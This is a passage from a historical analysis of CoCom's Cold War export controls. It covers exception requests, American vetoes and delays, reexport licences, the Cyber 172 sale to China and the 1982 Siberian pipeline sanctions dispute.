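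Exceptions were typically for modest sales, and the 836 that members approved in 1977 averaged about $256,000 each. In 1976, governments withdrew 36 very large requests worth $187 million in total, more than the combined value of the 884 that CoCom approved that year. Administrative exceptions added about $100 million a year by the late 1970s, though this estimate is rough because governments often reported them late.

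By Raanan's figures, the exceptions approved from 1971 to 1975 were worth $590 million, less than 1 per cent of the $86 billion that members exported to proscribed destinations in those years. That percentage is a poor measure of how much trade the embargo prevented, because most goods were not on the list and needed no exception, and some firms with listed goods presumably expected a refusal and did not apply.

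### How the purpose of exceptions changed

In the 1950s, exceptions helped the United States avoid punishing its allies under the Battle Act. By consenting to a request, American officials could keep an allied sale within the rules and avoid a public quarrel over aid. The State Department's annual report to Congress on the Act listed the products, values and destinations of each presidential waiver, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy* suggests that the prospect of being listed deterred allies from some sales.

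During the détente of the 1970s, exceptions became a regular channel for trade, and American computer firms used it heavily. Members relaxed the embargo more by approving exceptions than by shortening the list. The list had 156 items in September 1969 and still had 149 in March 1976, while the annual value of approved exceptions rose from $19 million to $162 million between those years. Exceptions suited a government worried about Soviet purchases better than removing items did, because it could still examine each buyer and object to the next sale.

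After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, most advanced sales to it could no longer be approved as exceptions. President Carter halted American licences for technology exports to the Soviet Union, and the "no exceptions" policy followed in 1980. The policy covered items that required full review, but the United States exempted some goods, including certain medical equipment and spare parts for products that the Soviet Union had already bought. Governments could still license less advanced items at national discretion.

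Accounts differ on whose policy it was to allow no exceptions for the Soviet Union while it occupied Afghanistan. Wallerstein and Snyder (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, write that the allies agreed not to propose any during the occupation. The National Academies panel similarly described a policy that Washington persuaded its partners to adopt. GAO presented it as an American policy that bound everyone because the United States would have rejected any such request. Both descriptions can be true, since the American veto was enough to block every request, while the allies' agreement probably did more to keep them from exporting anyway under a national interest exception.

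The "no exceptions" policy affected more than listed products, because CoCom's "general technology" note required full review for certain manufacturing technology even when the finished product was not controlled. A former senior Commerce Department official told GAO that the note and the policy together had imposed a virtual embargo on microelectronic technology for the Soviet Union throughout the 1980s.

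Few of the sales that the policy stopped appear in the records as refusals. Between 1987 and 1989, American officials rejected 4 per cent of licence applications for the Soviet Union, worth $32 million. They returned another 24 per cent, worth $978 million, "without action", which also prevented the sale. Many of the returned applications were for items under full review, and the firms preferred a return to a formal denial. Others failed because a firm would not supply more information or the sale fell through, so the share of the $978 million that the policy stopped is unknown.

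The United States ended the policy in May 1989, after Soviet forces had left Afghanistan, and began to consider such sales case by case. Little trade followed at first, with officials approving about $1.3 million of exports at the full-review level from June to December 1989, mostly computers and related equipment. In May 1990 they were still considering two applications that the Commerce Department expected to set precedents. One was for five mainframes, each at least twelve times as powerful as a machine that needed no licence. The other was for materials for a fibre-optic line across the Soviet Union.

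American exception requests, once mainly for the Soviet Union, were mainly for China by 1987, according to the National Academies panel. In 1985 CoCom's members approved a faster procedure for Chinese cases and accepted an American proposal to raise the technical level at which a sale to China needed their approval. Officials called this threshold the "China Green Line", and for goods below it a government only had to notify the others. This reversed the old China differential, as China now received easier treatment than the Soviet Union. In 1979 West German officials had feared that a differential in China's favour might cause CoCom to disintegrate, but this did not happen. Washington tightened its own licensing for China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989.

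### The proposal to make approval the norm

After the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, members had to decide how much of the embargo to keep. In May 1990 the White House announced that President Bush wanted to overhaul the list completely (Fitzwater, 1990, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Modifications of Export Controls*). Members met in Paris that June, removed 30 entries from the industrial list and agreed to replace the rest with a shorter "core list". They also agreed to give Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland easier treatment in limited areas.

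In 1991, the National Academies' *Elements of a New Response* proposed a larger change. Members would sharply shorten the control list and presume approval of any sale to the Soviet Union or Eastern Europe for civilian use, if the buyer accepted conditions that CoCom set and could verify. The report argued that support for controls on dual-use goods was eroding, and that this approach would permit legitimate trade while still slowing improvements in the Soviet military.

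Every buyer would promise not to put the goods to military use or pass them on without permission. Inspectors would visit only some buyers, depending on the item and the risk, and sometimes without warning. The report suggested that the inspector could be the exporting country's enforcement agency, a joint CoCom team modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, the exporter itself, or a private company that CoCom had certified. The arrangement was partly a response to the allies' dislike of American officials checking goods on foreign soil, since buyers would agree to possible visits as an ordinary term of sale and the inspectors need not be American.

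The National Academies also wanted CoCom to publish its standard conditions for favourable consideration as far as possible. Members kept these conditions secret, so exporters could not design a sale to meet them, and some did not try to sell to proscribed countries at all. Countries outside CoCom that cooperated with its controls complained that they had no vote and had to send their cases through a member. The report proposed letting them observe and contribute to case reviews.

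Verification was the weak point of the plan, especially for computers. An inspector can confirm that a machine is still in the hospital that bought it, but it is much harder to find out what calculations it has run. The report partly allowed for this by accepting that, for some items, no conditions would at first reduce the risk enough. Strict and lenient governments would also still have had to agree on the conditions, and a government that wanted fewer sales could have pressed for conditions that few buyers could meet. The plan's advantage was that members would have argued about this once for each type of product instead of for every sale.

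Members adopted part of this programme. On 23 May 1991, after cutting controls by one-third the previous June, they agreed on a core list that would halve the existing controls from 1 September (Fitzwater, 1991, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Multilateral Export Controls*). This removed controls on most of the computers that the United States then exported. Firms could sell minicomputers such as Digital's VAX 8420 to the Soviet Union without a licence, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. Members also continued to ease controls for Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, which had signed agreements to stop Western technology from reaching the Soviet Union.

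For items still on the list, the United States promised to keep presuming approval of sales to genuine civilian buyers for civilian purposes. The National Academies had proposed something similar, but this was American policy and already in effect. Fitzwater did not announce such a presumption for CoCom as a whole, or any joint inspections.

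## The United States as largest applicant and main objector

In the 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other CoCom member. In the middle of the decade, about four in ten of the requests before the committee were for American sales. The United States also raised nearly all the objections that led to refusals. According to GAO, American officials thought of their country as "the conscience of COCOM", restraining allies who might put trade before security.

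### The American share of requests

CoCom members approved 4,423 exceptions from 1971 to 1975, and 2,178 of them, or 49 per cent, were American. Of the 1,035 approved in 1978, 500, or 48 per cent, were American. William Root of the State Department gave these figures to a House subcommittee in May 1979. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* uses them to show that the United States made about half of all requests, but they cover only approved requests. The same study reproduces a count by the researchers Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre that also includes refused, withdrawn and pending requests. The American share is lower in that count.

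| Year | All requests | American requests | American share, per cent | All approvals | American approvals | American share, per cent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1971–73 | – | – | – | 1,534 | at least 813 | at least 53 |
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 41 | 1,243 | – | – |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 44 | 1,646 | – | – |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 43 | 884 | 432 | 49 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 39 | 836 | 358 | 43 |
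| 1978 | – | – | – | 1,035 | 500 | 48 |

The row for 1971–73 comes from subtraction. Members approved 2,889 requests in 1974 and 1975 together, which leaves 1,534 for the three earlier years. The United States had 1,365 requests before the committee in 1974 and 1975. Even if members approved all of them, at least 813 of the 2,178 American approvals must date from 1971–73.

In 1987 the National Academies panel wrote that the United States had "consistently submitted a majority" of the requests, but gave no figures. The statement is wrong for 1974–77. It may be right for 1971–73, when the United States received a majority of approvals, though it may not have made a majority of requests. In 1978 it received less than half of the approvals, and it probably made less than half of the requests too, since its requests usually succeeded more often than other members'.

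The panel may also have been right about its own time. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987) reports that the United States submitted 287 China cases to CoCom in January 1986 and 187 in April 1987. These appear to be monthly counts. American firms made about 10,200 licence applications for China in 1985, and the Commerce Department passed roughly 30 per cent of its China cases to other agencies. Many of those cases then went to Paris. Even at the lower monthly rate, the United States would have submitted more than 2,200 China cases a year, which is more than all members' requests in any year from 1974 to 1977. There is no total for all members in the 1980s, so it is plausible but unproven that the United States submitted a majority of requests.

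The American share was smaller by value. In 1977 approved American requests were worth $55 million out of $214 million, or 26 per cent, down from 44 per cent the year before. The average approved American request in 1977 was worth about $154,000, compared with about $332,000 for other members.

The two sets of figures contain discrepancies. Root's testimony gives 886 approvals for 1977, but only 836 fits the total of 1,087 requests. The American outcomes for that year add up to 418, one short of the printed 419. The figures also show no refused American requests in 1977 but give their value as $0.03 million. A single refused American request worth about $30,000 would explain both the missing case and the value.

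### Refusals

CoCom seldom refused a request outright. It refused 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 (just under 1 per cent) and 31 of 1,087 in 1977 (about 3 per cent). The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, and the exception may have been the small American request.

The next table compares the outcomes of American requests with those of the other fourteen members.

| Outcome | American, 1976 | Other members, 1976 | American, 1977 | Other members, 1977 |
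|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approved | 432 | 452 | 358 | 478 |
| Refused | 0 | 36 | 0 | 31 |
| Withdrawn | 7 | 29 | 5 | 39 |
| Pending | 18 | 83 | 55 | 121 |
| Total as printed | 457 | 600 | 419 | 668 |

CoCom refused 6 per cent of requests from members other than the United States in 1976 and 5 per cent in 1977. The printed figures record 101 refusals from 1974 to 1977, none of them of American requests.

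Other members may also have had doubts about the 30 requests the United States opposed in 1977. Some American officials told GAO that other governments might be leaving the detailed scrutiny to the United States, which then took the blame for holding up trade. A government that expected an American objection had little reason to offend an ally by adding its own. Members could also accept a sale reluctantly. Gong writes that Japan did so in November 1978 because it had no compelling reason to oppose a West German request to sell Siemens computers to Chinese universities.

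### Why American requests were not refused

American departments had already screened their own firms' applications by the criteria they used for allied requests, so they had rejected the riskiest American sales before CoCom considered them. These figures, which suggest favouritism, would therefore look much the same if Washington had treated everyone alike.

Suppose that American and allied firms each propose 100 sales, and that five in each group are too risky by American standards but acceptable to every other member. American officials reject the five American sales before submission, so CoCom receives 95 American requests and refuses none. The allied governments submit all 100 of theirs, and the United States blocks five. Washington has applied the same standard to both groups, but the refusal rate is 0 per cent for American requests and 5 per cent for allied ones.

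In one real case of this kind, the American firm Burroughs planned in February 1975 to sell China a large computer, the B-7700. Burroughs argued that the machine was no more capable than computers already sold to the Soviet Union. The State Department objected, and in September a board of the Secretaries of Commerce, State and Defense rejected the application because it considered the computer too sophisticated for China. The sale does not appear among CoCom's refusals because the United States never requested an exception for it.

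The refusal figures therefore cannot show whether Washington favoured American firms. Testing that would require comparing how often American officials refused similar American and allied sales, including American sales they blocked at home.

Other members sometimes obstructed American requests. In July 1978 the United States asked CoCom to approve the sale of an IBM 370/138 computer to a factory in Shenyang. Japan protested that it should have made the request, because the main parts came from outside the United States and IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine. West Germany, which had had similar disputes over IBM's German subsidiary, supported Japan. The United States withdrew its request in September, Japan submitted its own, and CoCom approved it. The dispute was about who had the right to apply, and nobody seems to have argued that the sale was dangerous.

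### What the refusal rate leaves out

The veto was more important than a refusal rate of 3 per cent suggests. In 1976 members other than the United States had requests worth $367 million before CoCom. The committee approved $91 million and refused $24 million. Governments withdrew another $186 million, and $66 million was still pending. By value, the committee approved a quarter of what these members requested, compared with 90 per cent of what the United States requested.

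The withdrawn allied requests averaged $6.4 million each, about 30 times as much as the approved ones. Some governments probably withdrew because they expected a refusal, but others may have done so because the customer changed its mind or bought elsewhere. The year was also exceptional, since withdrawals in 1977 totaled only $9 million. They remained common by number, however, and GAO found 16 withdrawals and 12 rejections in the second half of 1977.

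CoCom also counted a sale as approved even if an objection had delayed or changed it. In 1974 a French oil-survey company and the French subsidiary of Control Data, an American computer firm, agreed to supply China with a Cyber 172 computer for processing seismic data. The deal was worth $6.7 million. Because the computer was American technology, the sale needed an American licence, which Control Data applied for in May 1975. American officials worried that the Chinese might use the computer for military work and neither approved nor refused the application for 17 months.

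Control Data finally satisfied them by arranging for a technician to stay at the site for 18 months, with the possibility of later visits. In October 1976 the Commerce Department approved the sale and the American delegate in Paris withdrew the objection to the French request. The computer reached China in September 1979.

The refusal rate also leaves out sales that governments never proposed, such as those that the "no exceptions" policy ruled out after the invasion of Afghanistan. A low rate can therefore mean that the committee was lenient, or that governments knew what Washington would reject and did not ask.

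### Why the United States applied so often

The most common explanation is the American lead in computers. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* points out that computers and related technology were among the most frequent entries on the embargo list, and that American firms were often the preferred or only supplier. CoCom's limits depended on performance, so a firm with a better machine was more likely to need an exception. According to Gong, the State Department found in March 1972 that the special controls on China restricted the more sophisticated American products but not those of less advanced producers.

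The values for 1977 do not fit this explanation well. Members approved computer sales worth $168 million that year, but all approved American requests, including those for computers, came to only $55 million. At least $113 million of the computer sales, or two-thirds, must have come from other members' requests. This is approximate, because the computer figures may not cover exactly the same sales as the totals. Some of the allied requests were for American technology, such as the Cyber 172, so the American lead could have produced requests from France or Japan as well as from the United States.

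American firms may also have been more cautious. The National Academies panel found that when it was unclear whether CoCom controlled a product, American firms tended to refuse the order or apply for approval, while foreign firms were more likely to accept the order and ship the goods. This would produce many small, uncontroversial American requests, like those recorded in 1977. But the panel did not count such cases, and the average American request could have been small for other reasons, such as a larger share of minor equipment in American sales.

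The opening of China explains little of the American share in the early 1970s. President Nixon lifted the total American embargo in April 1971, but trade grew slowly. About forty American business people attended the Canton trade fair in April 1972 and signed contracts worth $1.78 million, less than 1 per cent of the fair's total. Until 1978 China traded less with the United States than with Britain or France.

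China matters much more for the 1980s. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the value of American licences for China rose from $374 million in 1980 to almost $5.5 billion in 1985. Computing equipment made up about 80 per cent of the value approved in 1986, so many requests at that time reflected both Chinese demand and American strength in computers. The fall in American cases by April 1987 followed CoCom's easing of its China controls in 1985.

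### Four kinds of dominance

A government can dominate a committee like CoCom by blocking what other members want, setting the agenda, using economic leverage (offering rewards or threatening penalties), or controlling the supply of the goods so that others cannot sell them without its help. The table gives a rough judgement of how much of each kind of power Washington had.

| Kind of power | 1950s | 1970s | 1980s |
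|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Strong, until Britain broke ranks in 1957 | Strong | Strong |
| Setting the agenda | Strong at first, then shared with Britain | Moderate | Strong |
| Economic leverage | Strong at first, then fading | Weak | Limited |
| Control of supply | Strong | Strong in computers, weaker elsewhere | Moderate |

Every member had the same veto, and the United States stood out only because it used its veto much more often. Britain's break over China in 1957 showed that this power had limits, but members rarely defied it openly.

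The United States supplied most of the first lists but soon had to compromise on their length. CoCom cut the lists in 1954 after proposals from Britain. The notes to *Trade as a strategic weapon* show that the United States then brought its own list close to the shorter CoCom one. In return for the cuts, the allies tacitly agreed to enforce the controls better.

In the 1970s other members also won changes. Japan proposed in December 1971 that CoCom abolish its China Committee, and every member had agreed by the end of January. The United States was still the most active member in list reviews. In the 1978–79 review it made proposals on 39 items and then counterproposals on another 20.

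American influence over the agenda was greatest in the 1980s. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States proposed easier treatment for China than for the Soviet Union. Norway and the Netherlands quickly supported the idea, while France asked for approval of three of its pending sales to China. In July 1981 President Reagan persuaded allied leaders to call CoCom's first ministerial meeting in 25 years. The ministers met in January 1982, began a full review of the list and called for national controls of "equal effectiveness".

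American economic leverage over the other members depended at first on aid and faded with it. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* concluded in 1979 that members' growing trade and diplomatic ties with the East had removed whatever leverage remained. Japan was a partial exception. It had depended on the United States for aid and military protection, and it followed the American lead in foreign policy well into the 1960s.

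American control of supply lasted longer. Wallerstein and Snyder write that the United States had a virtual monopoly on some technologies in CoCom's early years and controlled many of them alone. In 1977 more than a quarter of other members' exception requests still included equipment or technology that needed an American licence. But the other members' industries were catching up. China's trade ministry reported in November 1973 that the American lead in civilian technology was shrinking and that West Germany was ahead in fields such as metallurgy and machinery. By 1987 the National Academies panel regarded other CoCom countries as sources of equally sophisticated goods.

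### Leadership and the cost of exceptions

None of these powers fully explains why other governments accepted new controls, since adding an item to the list required their consent. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno puts more weight on American leadership. In *Trade as a strategic weapon*, he treats winning allied support as by far the hardest task American officials faced in the early 1950s, harder than settling their own strategy or resisting pressure at home to coerce the allies. The Korean War helped them by making Western European governments more willing to restrict trade.

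Lisa Martin, another political scientist, offers a more general explanation in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992). She argues that a government leading sanctions wins more cooperation when its commitment is credible, which it can show by bearing costs itself and by working through international institutions. The United States could bear such costs fairly easily in the 1950s. Wallerstein and Snyder note that its economy was so much stronger than those of its allies that it could afford to lose sales to lead the embargo.

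By this reasoning, the many American requests of the 1970s weakened American leadership even when the sales themselves were harmless. The United States was asking others to give up trade while seeking more exceptions than anyone else. It still gave up some trade itself, because it kept controls on goods that its allies could sell freely. But some of its approved sales mattered militarily. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study comparing CoCom with today's controls on China, cites the precision machines for making ball bearings that the American firm Bryant Grinder sold to the Soviet Union. They probably helped Soviet engineers improve missile guidance.

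The study also says that other members asked for more exceptions when Washington did. The counts partly fit this. From 1974 to 1975 American requests rose by 41 per cent and other members' by 23 per cent, and the next year both fell by about 40 per cent. But members may have been responding to the same events rather than to each other. Orders from the East rose and fell, and a list review completed in the mid-1970s changed which goods needed an exception.

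Better evidence suggests that Washington weakened CoCom by bypassing it. In February 1979 the State Department decided that allies wanting to sell sensitive items to China should approach the United States directly at the highest political level and avoid discussing special arrangements in CoCom. According to Gong, Japanese officials complained that countries like the United States and Britain were putting diplomatic goals ahead of CoCom's procedures.

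In *Economic Containment*, his 1992 history of CoCom, Mastanduno also links the decline of the strategic embargo to export competition and to "tactical linkage", the use of trade to influence Soviet behaviour. He treats 1981–89 as a separate period, in which the United States tried to strengthen the committee through leadership. The Reagan administration put money and staff into CoCom's headquarters, and in the 1985 overhaul it obtained new controls that it could not have secured with its veto alone.

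## American delays and reexport licences

West German officials who spoke to the Office of Technology Assessment in 1979 considered CoCom necessary and useful. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, most of their criticisms concerned the American role in it, especially the long waits for reexport licences and inconsistent American policy. Delays in Washington could end a sale, as a veto could. Some of the delay arose because the United States claimed a licensing power that no other member did.

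### How a reserve could stop a sale

Suppose the American delegate reserved an opinion on the British request to sell a computer to the Polish chemical works. Britain could not have gone ahead without American consent, even though the United States had not refused the sale. If the chemical works needed the computer by a fixed date, it might have cancelled the order or bought a machine from a country outside CoCom. Britain would then have withdrawn the request, and CoCom would have counted it as withdrawn rather than refused.

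A reserve was also easier to defend than a refusal, because the delegate did not have to argue that the sale was dangerous. GAO found that the American delegation sometimes could not tell other members why a decision was taking so long, so those governments had difficulty explaining the delay to their exporters. GAO did not establish how many requests were withdrawn because of American delay.

### Five departments and one answer

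The United States also decided its position by unanimity, since the State Department could not answer CoCom until the other departments agreed. A British request could therefore need the consent of thirteen other governments and five American departments. Any one of those departments could delay a decision by the fifteen-country committee.

Each department could send a request to several of its specialists, who had other work and often no separate funding for these reviews. The procedure was much the same as for an American firm's licence application, and GAO concluded that it was not designed to meet CoCom's deadlines. Some of the officials involved did not know about the deadlines.

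American exporters had to wait as well. In 1976 a presidential task force estimated in a draft report that getting CoCom's approval added an average of 40 days to most American export cases. According to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* (1991), members submitted about 1,500 requests in each of 1988 and 1989, nearly half of them American, up from 1,087 in 1977.

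Presidents and officials tried to speed up the process. Before the 1974 review of computer controls, Kissinger and Flanigan, two senior White House aides, passed on a presidential order to simplify how departments handled computer licences. The State Department tried again after CoCom members discussed their procedures in October 1977. The chairman of the American interagency committee's executive group warned that CoCom might not survive as an effective body unless the United States improved.

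The State Department wanted the American delegate to be able to approve routine requests that had clear precedents. In a trial, the delegation recommended an answer to each of 27 requests while the departments carried out their usual review. The departments reached the same position in 25 cases, so the review in Washington had delayed those answers without changing them.

The trial was small, and the two cases in which the delegation and the departments disagreed could justify caution. At the same rate, they would have disagreed about 15 of the 202 requests that the United States handled in the first half of 1977. But the State Department was asking for authority only over routine requests. Many other delegates already had wider authority, and one could decide on changes to the control list. The American departments mostly accepted the idea, but by March 1979 they were still studying what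 counted as a clear precedent.

Another reform worked better. The Defense Department set technical limits within which the Commerce Department could decide on computer requests by itself, and the State Department found that this sped up decisions. The departments also gave Commerce sole authority over four other product lines, but few CoCom requests involved them.

### What the auditors measured in 1977

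In July 1977 American officials at CoCom reported that, in the first six months of the year, the United States had decided 41 of 202 requests by the date of their first discussion and another 31 within the two-week extension. The other 130, nearly two-thirds, took longer.

GAO examined 76 requests that CoCom settled in the second half of 1977. The sample included all 12 rejections, all 16 withdrawals and all 6 approvals of requests dating from before 1977. The other 42 were a random fifth of the requests both submitted and approved in 1977.

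The auditors examined how long governments reserved their opinions on the 48 requests that did not need an American reexport licence. The United States reserved its opinion on at least 25 of these, and other members did so on only five. For the 45 requests with usable records, the American reserve averaged 36.1 days. The longest reserve by any other member on each request averaged 0.9 days.

The sample overrepresented difficult cases because GAO included only one in five routine approvals. The American reserve averaged 85.2 days on the 16 requests that members rejected, withdrew or had carried over from 1976, and 9.0 days on the 29 routine approvals. Counting each routine approval as about five requests reduces the American average to about 17 days and that of the slowest other member to about half a day, so the United States was still far slower than anyone else.

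Applicants caused some of the delay. In five cases that the United States reserved for more than 90 days, American licensing officers said that the original requests contained too little information to assess. The applicant governments took 85 to 266 days to supply more. If all five cases were among the 45 requests with usable records, they account for at least 450 of the roughly 1,600 days of American reserve. Better applications would have reduced the delay, but most of it would probably have remained.

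### A second American power

Every member had a veto, but only the United States required reexport licences. A reexport licence was American permission for another country to export goods containing controlled American parts or technology. A French firm that wanted to resell a controlled American component had to apply to the Commerce Department for a new licence, as an American firm would, and had to apply again for each later resale.

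The reexport licence fell outside the unanimity rule because other members had no vote on it. Even if all fifteen governments approved a French sale in CoCom, American law could still forbid it. American law also covered goods that CoCom did not control, including those on the longer American national list. A foreign firm that reexported without a required licence risked losing access to American supplies.

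Washington could process these licences quickly when it wanted to. In 1971 Britain asked permission for John Brown Engineering to sell gas turbine generating sets to China. The sets used components and know-how from the American firm General Electric. Gong writes that the Commerce Department promised an answer within two weeks, half the usual time. John Brown signed a £3.5 million contract that December and completed delivery eight months later.

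By 1977 many cases were taking much longer. GAO compared the 28 requests in its sample that needed a reexport licence with the 48 that did not. The last row of the table is adjusted to give both groups the same mix of difficult and routine cases.

| Requests | Licence needed: number | Average days to decision | No licence needed: number | Average days to decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rejected, withdrawn or carried over from 1976 | 17 | 286.9 | 17 | 108.6 |
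| Submitted and approved in 1977 | 11 | 36.7 | 31 | 28.8 |
| All, as sampled | 28 | 188.7 | 48 | 57.1 |
| All, with the same mix of cases | – | about 125 | – | about 57 |

Cases that needed a reexport licence took an average of 188.7 days, compared with 57.1 days for those that did not. These averages exaggerate the effect of the licence because difficult cases made up 61 per cent of the first group and only 35 per cent of the second. If both groups had the second group's mix of cases, the averages would be about 125 and 57 days. Almost all of this remaining gap comes from the difficult cases, as routine approvals took only about eight days longer when they needed a reexport licence.

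Those eight days may be an underestimate. The routine cases include only requests that governments submitted and CoCom approved in the same year, so they would omit a request from autumn 1977 that a licence delayed into 1978. But the licence may not explain all of the 178-day gap between the difficult cases, because foreign firms probably used American parts in some of their most advanced products, which officials would have examined for longer anyway.

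At least three member governments responded by telling their firms to obtain the American licence before applying for a national licence and CoCom's approval. This may have shortened the wait for CoCom's approval in Paris, but exporters still had to wait for the licence from Washington.

West German officials also complained that they could not predict American decisions. They cited President Carter's refusal in July 1978 to let the American company Sperry-Univac export a computer for the Soviet news agency Tass. Carter reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French firm. The officials did not think human rights in the Soviet Union should determine whether a German company received a reexport licence.

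The State Department proposed a general licence that would let firms in CoCom countries send American components to proscribed destinations without applying each time. Officials had rejected the idea in 1973 because they thought many members' national controls were less effective than American ones. They rejected it again after 1977 but continued to study whether CoCom's review could replace the separate American licence for requests that came before the committee. GAO supported that change. American officials could still examine the sale and veto it in CoCom, so a second review of the same request added little protection.

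The National Academies panel argued in 1987 that if another government's controls were too weak to stop a dangerous sale, American controls applied from a distance were unlikely to do better. It also found that foreign-owned firms in CoCom countries often failed to seek American permission, especially when a product contained few American parts. The requirement to seek permission therefore probably imposed the longest delays on firms already trying to obey the rules.

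### The Cyber 172

The French request to sell China a Cyber 172 computer shows how the reexport licence and the American veto worked together. The French sellers, who included a subsidiary of the American manufacturer Control Data, began negotiating in February 1974. Control Data's Canadian subsidiary was offering the same computer to the same buyer, and the French group won the contract after six months.

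Control Data applied for the American licence in May 1975. Its computer was about as sophisticated as the Burroughs B-7700 but easier to approve, because it had the single purpose of processing seismic data, while the B-7700 had many possible uses.

Most of the delay came from disagreement over safeguards against military use. In September 1975 the French government pressed for a decision, but American officials were not ready. The National Security Council asked the CIA to study China's computer industry, and in October the CIA reported that Chinese computers were only as effective as American machines of ten years earlier and that China would not accept inspections. The Chinese trading company was reluctant even to say who would use the machine. The State Department eventually agreed to accept a letter with most of the relevant information in place of the formal statement it required from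 Soviet buyers.

In March 1976, ten months after the application, the Commerce Department told Control Data its conditions. They were stricter than the company had expected and included a limit on how the seismic centre could use the computer for at least three years. According to Gong, the Chinese buyer would never have agreed to this. In May Control Data proposed the service contract that settled the matter, under which a technician would stay at the site. The Chinese accepted this in principle but would not give the technician unrestricted access to the computer.

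The approval came on 20 October 1976. The decision had taken 17 months, and for the first ten the company did not know what conditions it had to meet. Mao Zedong had died the month before the approval, and American officials described it as a gesture of support for China's new leaders. Administrative delays then held up delivery for almost three more years.

The review led China, which had refused inspections, to accept a foreign technician at the site as a safeguard. This gave American officials some assurance about the use of a computer much larger than any that capitalist firms had previously sold to China. But the timing also suited American diplomacy, so the case does not show that security checks alone required 17 months. France had almost no control over the pace, because it could not send the computer without an American licence unless it broke American law, and the American delegate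 was also holding up its request in CoCom.

### The Siberian pipeline

General Electric's technology and John Brown's turbines were also part of the sharpest dispute over American control of allied exports. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was planning a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry an extra 40 billion cubic metres of gas a year from Siberia to Western Europe, tripling Soviet gas exports to the region. Hardt and Gold (1982) set out the disagreement in *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a briefing for the US Congress. The Reagan administration argued that Western Europe would become vulnerable to a Soviet threat to cut off the gas, and that the Soviet Union would spend its earnings on Western technology. European governments wanted to depend less on OPEC oil, and their heavy industries needed the equipment orders.

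Poland's government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. President Reagan held the Soviet Union partly responsible and banned American companies from selling it equipment and technical data for refining and transmitting oil and gas. The ban took effect on 30 December and stopped General Electric from exporting rotors for the pipeline's compressors. French, West German, Italian and British companies, all relying on General Electric's patents, had contracts to supply those compressors. But one of the French companies, Alsthom-Atlantique, had a General Electric licence to make rotors and could replace the missing ones.

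On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to equipment made by foreign subsidiaries of American companies or by foreign firms under American licences. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he gave the aim as reconciliation in Poland and did not mention Soviet military strength.

The new regulations, issued on 22 June, covered much more than the resale of American parts. As the European Community (1982) explained in a formal protest that August, companies in Europe under American ownership or control now needed American permission to sell oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, even if it contained no American parts or technology. The regulations also covered foreign products made directly from American technical data, much as the foreign direct product rule does today. They could apply even if the data had left the United States years earlier.

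The Community argued that international law generally lets a state regulate conduct on its own territory and the conduct of its own nationals. It held that a company incorporated and registered in France was French, whoever owned its shares, and that goods and technology had no nationality. Some European firms had promised in their contracts to follow American export rules, but the Community said that a private contract could not give the United States authority over conduct in Europe. It also objected that the United States was demanding that European firms follow its export rules, although American law restricted American companies from taking part in foreign boycotts.

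These arguments were strongest where an American shareholder was a firm's only connection with the United States. A firm that had bought American technology and agreed to conditions on its use had less reason to be surprised, although the rules also disrupted contracts already under way. The United States had based the measures on its foreign policy powers rather than its national security powers, so the Community could object without disputing the need to keep military technology from the Soviet Union.

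Britain responded to the American measures before the Community protested. According to Hansard (1982), it issued an order on 30 June, and its trade minister, Peter Rees, later told the American Commerce Secretary that the measures would harm commercial relations with Europe. By early October, French, British, Italian and West German companies had defied the ban. The United States responded by barring exports of American oil and gas equipment and technology to these companies.

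An attempt in Congress to overturn the sanctions failed in September, but Reagan lifted them that November. It is unclear how much they could have delayed the pipeline. The administration estimated a delay of up to two years, but Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told a Senate subcommittee in July that the sanctions alone were unlikely to cause significant delay.

CoCom's unanimity rule did not protect the Europeans from Reagan's ban on oil and gas equipment. After martial law began in Poland, the United States proposed adding this equipment to CoCom's list, which any member could block. Reagan instead used American law, which did not require their consent. France had waited for the Cyber 172 licence when both governments accepted that computers for China needed some control. But in 1982 European governments rejected the purpose of the ban, and their firms shipped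 the equipment despite the penalties, which showed the limits of relying on American law.

Cogswell's *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* describes the result as a major crisis between the United States and its Western allies. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes American extraterritorial controls partly to frustration with poor allied enforcement. That may explain the reexport licences for computers but not the pipeline measures, since the allies had never agreed to control pipeline equipment. CoCom survived the dispute, and its members continued to negotiate tighter military controls and approved a major overhaul in 1985. This suggests that they distinguished the committee's purpose from American sanctions over Poland.

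### Designing out American parts

A foreign manufacturer could avoid reexport licences by building products without American components or technology. In 1979 GAO reported that firms were already finding or developing substitutes because of the delays. With each substitution, an American supplier lost a sale and the United States could claim control over fewer foreign products.

Resentment spread beyond the firms that needed licences. In February 1986 the European Parliament urged member states to adopt laws like Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act, which blocked the application of American restrictions. The National Academies panel reported in 1987 that foreign hostility to reexport controls was out of proportion to the burden they then imposed. Many firms ignored the rules, but the allies saw the controls as an infringement of sovereignty and a sign that Washington did not trust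 them.

A National Academies delegation heard similar objections when it visited Europe in the spring of 1990. British industrialists called reexport controls "damned interference" and said many firms avoided working with American companies because American policy might change. French industrialists said they had to comply with two sets of laws and that the American rules had forced firms to design American components out of their products. They also complained that the rules were complicated and available only in English.

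West German industry representatives were more cautious. The director of the Federation of German Industries said that few German firms had deliberately avoided American components to escape the controls, although they considered American suppliers unreliable. Representatives of the electrical industry thought that some firms might want to do so. These differences make it hard to judge how common the practice was. The delegation collected opinions from people with an interest in looser controls and did not count redesigned products or lost American sales. But the German director's doubts about the scale of redesign are more credible because he had good reason to complain about American policy.

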